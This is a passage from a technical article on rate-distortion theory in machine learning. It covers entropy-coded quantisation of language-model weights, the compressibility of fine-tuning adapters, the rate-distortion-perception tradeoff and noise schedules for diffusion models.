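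Lifar and colleagues prove that, in the limit of high rates and many rows, the method needs 0.255 bits per weight more than water-filling, whatever the covariance. This is the usual excess from rounding numbers one at a time. GPTQ, a widely used method, performs the same sequence of roundings but with equal spacing for all columns. Even with an entropy coder, it needs a further ½ log₂ of the ratio of the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of the ℓ_ii², which is 0.27 bits per weight in the example. This further excess has no upper limit, because a single input that the others almost determine can push the geometric mean towards zero.

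An entropy coder can use fractions of a bit, so the obstacle that D'Alberto and colleagues found for whole bits does not arise here. The table gives the perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B on WikiText-2, which is 9.76 without compression. *Perplexity* measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. QTIP quantises many weights jointly. The rates of the other two methods differ from the stated ones by up to 0.06 bits.

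| Bits per weight | WaterSIC | GPTQ with entropy coding | QTIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.19 | 86.80 | 18.67 |
| 3 | 10.57 | 13.99 | 11.17 |
| 4 | 9.92 | 10.66 | 10.12 |

Uncompressed Qwen3-8B has a perplexity of 9.73. At 2.125 bits, WaterSIC reached 11.37, compared with 13.97 for GPTQ with entropy coding. At 4.125 bits the two were nearly equal, at 9.79 and 9.81. The largest gains came at low rates, although the theorem covers high rates. Some of these gains may be due to refinements in the full method, which shrinks the rounded values, corrects for errors in earlier layers and sets to zero the weights of inputs with almost no variance. Lifar and colleagues did not measure how fast a model with entropy-coded weights runs on real hardware.

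### When the output is a probability

The last layer of a language model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This layer holds 21 per cent of the parameters of Llama-3.2-1B. Most compression methods leave its weights at 16 bits each, so a nominal "2-bit" version of the model averages nearly 5 bits per weight. Cavalcanti and Wilson (2026) argue in *SoftWater* that squared error on the scores is the wrong measure for compressing this layer, and replace it with the relative entropy between the original and the compressed model's probabilities.

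For small changes δ in the scores, the relative entropy is about ½ δᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)δ nats, where p is the vector of probabilities. Cavalcanti and Wilson simplify this expression in two ways. They treat the errors in different rows of the weight matrix as uncorrelated, and they assume that a token's p_k(1 − p_k) is unrelated to the covariance of the activations. The squared error of row k then has the weight μ_k = E[p_k(1 − p_k)], and the best grid spacing for row k and column i is

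c / (√μ_k · ℓ_ii).

The column factor is the same as in WaterSIC. The row factor gives finer grids to tokens to which the model often assigns high probability. If μ_k is 100 times larger for one token than for another, the first token's weights get 3.3 more bits each. Word frequencies are so unequal that differences of this size are common. For tokens that hardly appear in the calibration text, the formula would make the grid far too coarse, so SoftWater blends the measured probabilities with a uniform distribution.

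In tests on five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, SoftWater had a lower relative entropy than WaterSIC at 59 of 60 points. At 2 bits, it reduced the relative entropy by a factor of 6.5 to 8.3. On versions of Llama-3.2-1B with the other layers already compressed, a 2-bit output layer reduced total storage by 45 to 60 per cent and raised perplexity by 2.9 to 3.7 per cent. The allocation depends on which words occur in the calibration text. Cavalcanti and Wilson found that calibration text from the domain where the model would be used always gave the best results in that domain.

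### One codebook for every covariance

Both methods need a decoder that has the spacing of every column. A chip that decodes weights would ideally use one fixed codebook for all layers, whatever their activations. Harbuzova, Ordentlich and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Price of universality in vector quantization is at most 0.11 bit*, study how many extra bits this restriction requires. Their encoder uses Σ to pick the codeword that causes the least error at the layer's output, but the codebook has to be the same for every Σ.

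For Gaussian weights with variance 1 and n large, they prove that a single codebook can achieve, for every covariance at once, the rate and distortion

R = (1/2n) Σ log₂(1 + λ_i/θ) and D = (1/n) Σ θλ_i/(λ_i + θ).

These are the equal-noise encoder's coding rate and error per component, so the coding rate is the rate needed with a codebook that favours no direction. In the running example at θ = 0.5, this encoder uses 0.14 bits more than water-filling, or about 0.05 bits per weight.

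The largest gap over all spectra is 0.11 bits per weight. Harbuzova and colleagues prove that the spectra with the largest gap have at most five distinct variances, and they found the 0.11 figure by searching such spectra numerically. If all the nonzero variances are equal, there is no gap. Rounding numbers one at a time leaves a gap more than twice as large as a universal codebook would. But the proof uses a random codebook, and nobody has yet constructed a universal codebook that a computer can search quickly.

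### How many bits does fine-tuning add?

*Fine-tuning* trains an existing model further on a particular task. A common technique, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small additional set called an *adapter*. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (David, Caillon and Allauzen, 2026) measures how far an adapter can be compressed before it loses its effect. The *behavioural rate* is the smallest file size, in bits per adapter value, that preserves 90 per cent of the improvement in loss on held-out examples.

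They use the Gaussian formula only as a predictor of this rate, not to allocate bits. Before fine-tuning, they compute the gradient of the loss for each training example, which gives the direction that example would change the weights. They then take the log-determinant of the gradients' second-moment matrix, by analogy with the Gaussian rate. The log-determinant is larger when the examples call for changes in many different directions.

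Across 24 fine-tuning runs in seven task families, the rank correlation between this statistic and the behavioural rate was 0.92 on Mistral-7B and 0.59 on Qwen2.5-7B. In later tests with the statistic fixed in advance, the correlation was −0.1 on Llama-3.1-8B and −0.4 on Qwen3-8B. David and colleagues conclude that the spectrum is informative within a model but does not transfer to others. It may not be reliably informative even within a model, because a new set of runs on Qwen2.5-7B gave a correlation of only 0.1.

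A simpler predictor worked better, although it requires a trained adapter. It compares how much one-bit coding shrinks the adapter with how far one can scale the adapter down before less than 90 per cent of the improvement remains. The typical error was 0.07 bits per value for 42 adapters on five models that were not used to set the rule.

The study also shows that minimising the squared error of the weights can fail to preserve a model's performance. At about 1 bit per value, an allocation that minimised this error for the adapter's weights had a relative error of 0.54, slightly below the 0.56 of uniform quantisation. Yet it preserved only 3 per cent of the improvement on GSM8K, compared with 86 per cent for uniform quantisation, because it had deleted rows that contributed little to the squared error but were important to the model's behaviour.

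In another experiment, David and colleagues trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems paired with explanations that belonged to other problems. The model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.6 to 23.7 per cent. Strong compression of the adapter then raised it to 82.9 per cent, so an exact copy would have performed worse. Compression weakened the adapter's strongest directions, which held most of the damage. Ordinary water-filling would have given those directions the most bits.

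## What changes when reconstructions must look like real data?

At 2 bits, the best reconstruction of the running example has component variances of 3.5, 0.5 and 0, compared with 4, 1 and 0.25 in the source. In photographs, the weakest components, which get no bits, are mostly fine detail, so a decoder that minimises squared error produces blurred pictures at low rates. Restoring the missing variance makes the output look real but increases the error and changes how the bits should be divided among the components.

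### Realism as a third quantity

Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, add a second limit to the definition of the rate-distortion function. Their *rate-distortion-perception function* is

R(D, P) = min I(X; X̂), over all random maps with E|X − X̂|² ≤ D and d(p_X, p_X̂) ≤ P.

Here d measures the distance between the distribution of the source and the distribution of the reconstructions. It does not depend on whether each reconstruction resembles its original. A decoder that discards the message and outputs a random photograph has P = 0, which means perfect realism, but its error is very large. A common choice for d is the squared *Wasserstein-2 distance*, the smallest expected squared difference between two variables with the given distributions. For two Gaussian variables with mean zero, it is the squared difference of their standard deviations.

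Blau and Michaeli prove that, under mild conditions, requiring perfect realism raises the rate-distortion curve, but that it at most doubles the squared error at a given rate. To see why the error at most doubles, suppose the decoder receives the best ordinary code and draws its output at random from the distribution of the source given that code (the *posterior*). The output then has exactly the distribution of the source. Given the code, the original and the output are independent draws from the same distribution, so their expected squared difference is twice the variance of one draw, or twice the ordinary error.

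### One Gaussian variable at one bit

For a Gaussian variable with variance 1 at a rate of 1 bit, posterior sampling gives an error of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary optimum. A simpler decoder does much better. The least-error reconstruction has a variance of 0.75, so multiplying it by 1/√0.75, or 1.155, restores the full variance. The error becomes

2 − 2√0.75 ≈ 0.268,

only 7 per cent above the minimum. In the picture of spheres for blocks of 100 draws, scaling moves the codewords from radius 8.66 out to radius 10, where the source blocks lie, and the distance from a block to its codeword grows from 5 to 5.18.

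Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Rate-Distortion-Perception Representations for Lossy Compression*, prove that no map with the same rate and perfect realism has a smaller error, and solve the cases in between. Chen and Khisti (2026), in *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory*, write the solution as a formula for the error, which at variance 1 and 1 bit is

D = 0.25 + [(0.134 − √P)⁺]².

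The number 0.134 is the difference between the standard deviations of the source (1) and the least-error reconstruction (0.866). Perfect realism adds little error at high rates and much more at low ones. It increases the error by 0.4 per cent at 3 bits and by 47 per cent at a tenth of a bit, and the increase approaches 100 per cent as the rate approaches zero.

All these solutions use the same code and differ only in the factor by which the decoder multiplies its output, so one encoder can serve every level of realism. For sources that are not Gaussian, Zhang and colleagues prove that an encoder built to minimize error can still reach perfect realism with at most twice the error. In their experiments on handwritten digits and house numbers, keeping one encoder and retraining only the decoder reduced performance only slightly. Chen and Khisti cite a proof that the Gaussian is again the worst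 case, in that no source with the same variance has a larger minimum error at the same rate and level of realism.

### Randomness that both sides share

Achieving the error of 0.268 requires the encoder and decoder to share a random seed, which is not needed in ordinary rate-distortion theory. With a fixed codebook, scaling can give each single draw in the output the right distribution, but whole blocks still come from a fixed list, and anyone who knew the list could tell them from real data. If the encoder and decoder use the seed to choose a new random codebook for every block, the outputs can have exactly the distribution of the source.

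In *Output-Constrained Lossy Source Coding With Application to Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2024) calculate how many shared random bits this takes. With R bits of message and C shared random bits per draw, the smallest error for a Gaussian variable of variance 1 is

2 − 2√[(1 − 2^(−2R))(1 − 2^(−2(R + C)))].

| Shared random bits per draw | Error at a rate of 1 bit |
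|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.380 |
| 1 | 0.323 |
| 2 | 0.282 |
| Unlimited | 0.268 |

With no shared randomness, posterior sampling is the best method. Sharing a couple of random bits per draw recovers most of the difference, and in practice two computers can generate as many shared bits as they like from one short seed.

Whether shared randomness is necessary depends on the definition of realism. Wagner (2022), in *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, requires a whole block of draws to have the right distribution, and finds that Blau and Michaeli's function is then the true limit only when shared randomness is unlimited. Chen and Khisti describe a proof that none is needed if each draw in the block only has to have the right distribution individually. The stricter definition is the relevant one for images, because a wrong relation between two correct-looking pixels is easy to see.

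### Every component gets some bits

When a source has several components, perfect realism requires the reconstruction to preserve the full variance of each one. Qian and colleagues solve this problem for Gaussian vectors and find that when the limits on error and realism are both active, every component gets a positive rate, however small its variance. This removes the most distinctive feature of reverse water-filling, which gives zero rate to components whose variance is below the water level.

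To see why, let ρ be the correlation between a single component and its reconstruction, both with variance λ. The error is 2λ(1 − ρ) and the rate is −½ ln(1 − ρ²) nats, which is about ρ²/2 when ρ is small. A small correlation therefore lowers the error in proportion to ρ but requires rate only in proportion to ρ², so it is always worth giving the component some rate. In the ordinary problem, the decoder can shrink its output, and the error is λ(1 − ρ²). Error and rate then both change in proportion to ρ² when ρ is small, so a weak component may not lower the error enough to justify any rate.

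Setting the derivatives equal across components gives the allocation. Write θ_i = λ_i(1 − ρ_i²) for the error of the best estimate of component i before scaling, so that its rate is ½ log₂(λ_i/θ_i), as in ordinary water-filling. At the optimum,

θ_i = κρ_i,

where κ is the same for all components. Each component has its own water level, and the level is lower for weaker components because their reconstructions are less correlated with the source. For the running example at 2 bits, κ is 0.650.

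| Variance | Bits for least error | Bits for perfect realism | Water level θ_i | Correlation ρ_i | Error after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.37 | 0.599 | 0.922 | 0.623 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.472 | 0.727 | 0.547 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.221 | 0.340 | 0.330 |

The total error is 1.50, compared with 1.25 without the realism requirement. If the encoder kept the ordinary allocation and the decoder scaled the two active components and filled in the third at random, the error would be 1.60. The best allocation therefore depends on the level of realism required. Qian and colleagues point out that one encoder cannot achieve the lowest error at every level, although it can for a single Gaussian variable.

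Partial realism has the same effect. Under the Wasserstein distance, the ordinary solution in this example has P = 0.352. Any limit below that requires every component to have some variance in the output, and correlating each component slightly with the source again adds almost nothing to the rate.

The difference from ordinary water-filling is largest at low rates. At zero rate, a perfectly realistic decoder outputs an independent random sample, with an error of twice the total variance, or 10.5 in the example. Qian and colleagues show that reducing this error by a small amount ε takes about ε²/(8 Σ λ_i²) nats. The first reduction of 0.1 takes 0.00007 nats, compared with 0.0125 in the ordinary problem. Each component's share of the rate is proportional to λ_i², so the three components get 94, 6 and 0.4 per cent, whereas ordinary water-filling gives everything to the first.

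At high rates the correlations approach 1, the water levels become equal, and the two solutions converge. Perfect realism then requires about (D/8n) Σ 1/λ_i extra nats, where n is the number of components. At a total error of 0.15, the example needs 6.48 bits without realism and about 0.05 bits more with it. Each component's share of the extra rate is proportional to 1/λ_i, so weak components account for most of it.

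### What survives the noise in a diffusion model

Many current image generators are *diffusion models*. In training, they add Gaussian noise to real images and a network learns to remove it. To generate an image, they start from pure noise and remove it in many small steps. A noisy copy of the data has the form

Z = √(1 − s) X + √s U,

where U is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every direction and s goes from 0 for clean data to 1 for pure noise. Dividing Z by √(1 − s) gives X plus noise of variance ν = s/(1 − s) in every direction. This is the equal-noise encoder again.

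For Gaussian data, the best denoiser recovers a fraction λ/(λ + ν) of each component's variance.

| Noise variance ν | Recovered from variance 4 | From variance 1 | From variance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| 4 | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 94% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.0625 | 98% | 94% | 80% |

A component is half recovered when the noise level equals its variance, so the noise level acts as a soft version of the water level. Reverse water-filling at θ = 1 would recover 75 per cent of the first component's variance and none of the others'.

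The spectrum of natural images falls roughly as a power law, so coarse structure emerges from the noise first and fine detail last, as *Principled Design of Diffusion-based Optimizers for Inverse Problems* (2026) explains. Good generation may not require this order. *Spectrally-Guided Diffusion Noise Schedules* (Esteves and Makadia, 2026) cites work by Falck and colleagues, who corrupted all frequencies equally and obtained images of similar quality.

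### Sending a noisy copy

A diffusion model can also serve as a compressor. *Lossy Compression with Gaussian Diffusion* (Theis, Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) proposes DiffC, which has no learned encoder. The sender adds noise to the pixels X and transmits the noisy copy Z by channel simulation, which uses shared randomness to send Z in little more than I(X; Z) bits. Adding more noise reduces the number of bits, so one model works at all rates.

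The receiver then has two ways to remove the noise. *Ancestral sampling* runs the generator from Z with fresh randomness at each step, which amounts to posterior sampling. The *probability-flow* method follows a deterministic equation that transforms the distribution of noisy data into that of clean data. For Gaussian data, it rescales each component to its original variance. With one Gaussian variable at 1 bit, ancestral sampling gives an error of 0.5 and probability flow gives 0.268, as already derived.

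Theis and colleagues show that when the source has several components, giving each the same noise is not optimal for either method. For ancestral sampling, the best noise follows reverse water-filling and gives exactly twice the ordinary error. For the flow, the best noise corresponds to the allocation θ_i = κρ_i, which Qian and colleagues later proved optimal among all maps with perfect realism. Here are the total errors for the running example at 2 bits.

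| Decoder | Best noise for each component | Equal noise |
|---|---|---|
| Least-error estimate (not realistic) | 1.25 | 1.36 |
| Probability flow | 1.50 | 1.53 |
| Ancestral sampling | 2.50 | 2.71 |

The choice of decoder matters far more than how the noise is divided among components. Theis and colleagues found the same with a Gaussian fitted to 16×16-pixel image patches, where dividing the noise equally performed nearly as well as the best division. At about 0.39 bits per dimension, water-filling noise for ancestral sampling left more than half of the components with no information.

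Some of these results hold beyond Gaussian data, provided the model has learned the distribution perfectly. For any smooth density, the flow's error approaches half that of ancestral sampling as the rate grows, a gain of 3 dB. If a rotation makes the components independent and each receives equal noise, no decoder with realistic reconstructions has a lower error than the flow. With water-filling noise, ancestral sampling reaches distortion D at a rate close to R(D/2) when the data are nearly Gaussian or the rate is high.

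On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the flow gained about 2.4 dB over ancestral sampling at high rates. Both methods had lower errors than BPG, a strong conventional codec, and HiFiC, a codec trained to produce realistic images. The flow also had clearly better realism scores than HiFiC. However, the rates for DiffC are estimates from an upper bound on the number of bits needed. The model used 1,000 denoising steps, and sending the whole noisy image at once would take time exponential in the number of bits.

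Sending the information in stages, from very noisy to less noisy, avoids the exponential computation. *Lossy Compression with Pretrained Diffusion Models* (2025) does this with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and needs less than 30 per cent more bits than the idealised method for the same error. The model needs no retraining because its usual training loss already measures the code length. If the sender then transmits the clean image exactly, the total code length equals the negative evidence lower bound, as *Flux as a Codec* (2026) notes. The method is still slow, and *Few-step Generative Models as Lossy Compression* (2026) identifies the many denoising steps as the main bottleneck. DiffC also controls only the rate, but *Training-Free Rate-Distortion-Perception Traversal With Diffusion* (2026) adds a way to trade realism against error with the same trained model.

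### Choosing noise levels from the spectrum

A diffusion model needs a *noise schedule*, the list of noise levels used in training and generation. Designers usually pick a standard curve, such as a cosine, and adjust it by hand, but recent methods derive the schedule from the data's spectrum. Like water-filling, these methods compare a level with the component variances. Water-filling picks one level to meet a limit on error, whereas a schedule passes through all levels, from above the largest variance to below the smallest, and divides computation among them. Esteves and Makadia cite a theoretical result that the training loss depends only on the two end points, not on the path between them. The path still matters in practice because real models take a limited number of steps and train on random samples of noise levels.

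Benita, Elad and Keshet (2025), in *Designing Scheduling for Diffusion Models via Spectral Analysis*, derive how a limited number of denoising steps affects the output for stationary Gaussian data. Each step multiplies each frequency by a known gain, so the product of the gains gives that frequency's standard deviation in the output. They choose the noise levels that bring these standard deviations closest to the true ones, √λ_i, in Wasserstein distance. When all variances are 1 and the criterion is relative entropy, the best schedule is exactly the cosine schedule that earlier researchers had found by trial and error.

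They then fitted a Gaussian to short clips of piano music and used the resulting schedule with a trained network. At every number of steps, this schedule produced clips whose covariance was closer to that of real clips than any standard schedule did, though the advantage shrank as the steps increased. The test measures only covariance, which the schedule was designed to match, so it is weak evidence of how the music sounds.

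Esteves and Makadia give each image its own noise schedule. They fit a power law to the image's spectrum, then set the largest noise level just high enough to drown out the strongest frequency and the smallest just low enough to leave the weakest intact. In the running example, a tolerance of 1 per cent would give noise variances from 400 down to 0.0025, and the information in the noisy copy would rise from 0.01 to 13 bits over that range. The image does not exist yet during generation, so a small separate model predicts the two parameters of its power law from the class label or text prompt.

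They compared this with SiD2, a diffusion model that works directly on pixels, using the same architecture and training. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) on ImageNet, with the number of denoising steps in brackets.

| Image size | Model | SiD2 | Schedule from the spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | Small | 1.62 (512) | 1.43 (160) |
| 128 | Large | 1.30 (512) | 1.30 (160) |
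| 256 | Small | 1.68 (512) | 1.42 (256) |
| 256 | Large | 1.37 (512) | 1.32 (256) |
| 512 | Small | 2.19 (512) | 1.79 (256) |
| 512 | Large | 1.53 (512) | 1.45 (320) |

The gains in quality are clear for the small model and slight for the large one, but both need far fewer steps. Most of the improvement comes from adapting the schedule to each image. With the small model at size 256, a single schedule equal to the median over many images scored 1.61. The spectrum does not determine the shape of the schedule. Spacing the levels evenly by frequency scored 5.16 and spacing them by power scored 5.18, while the successful schedule averages the two. The best models that work on compressed latents still do better, scoring as low as 1.13 in 50 steps.

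*Noise Scheduling as Information-Guided Allocation in Diffusion Training* (2026) directly estimates how fast uncertainty about the clean image grows with the noise, a rate for which the spectrum is only a proxy. The method does not assume Gaussian data because it estimates this rate from the denoising losses during training. It then adjusts how often each noise level occurs.

Methods that give different components different amounts of noise come closer to water-filling. *Variational Trajectory Optimization of Anisotropic Diffusion Schedules* (2026) learns a separate schedule for each group of principal components or frequencies, and *Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling* (2026) varies the noise it injects during generation according to how fully each frequency band has formed. These methods still have no bit budget. They choose the noise to improve the generated images, and every component must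 end up with its full variance.
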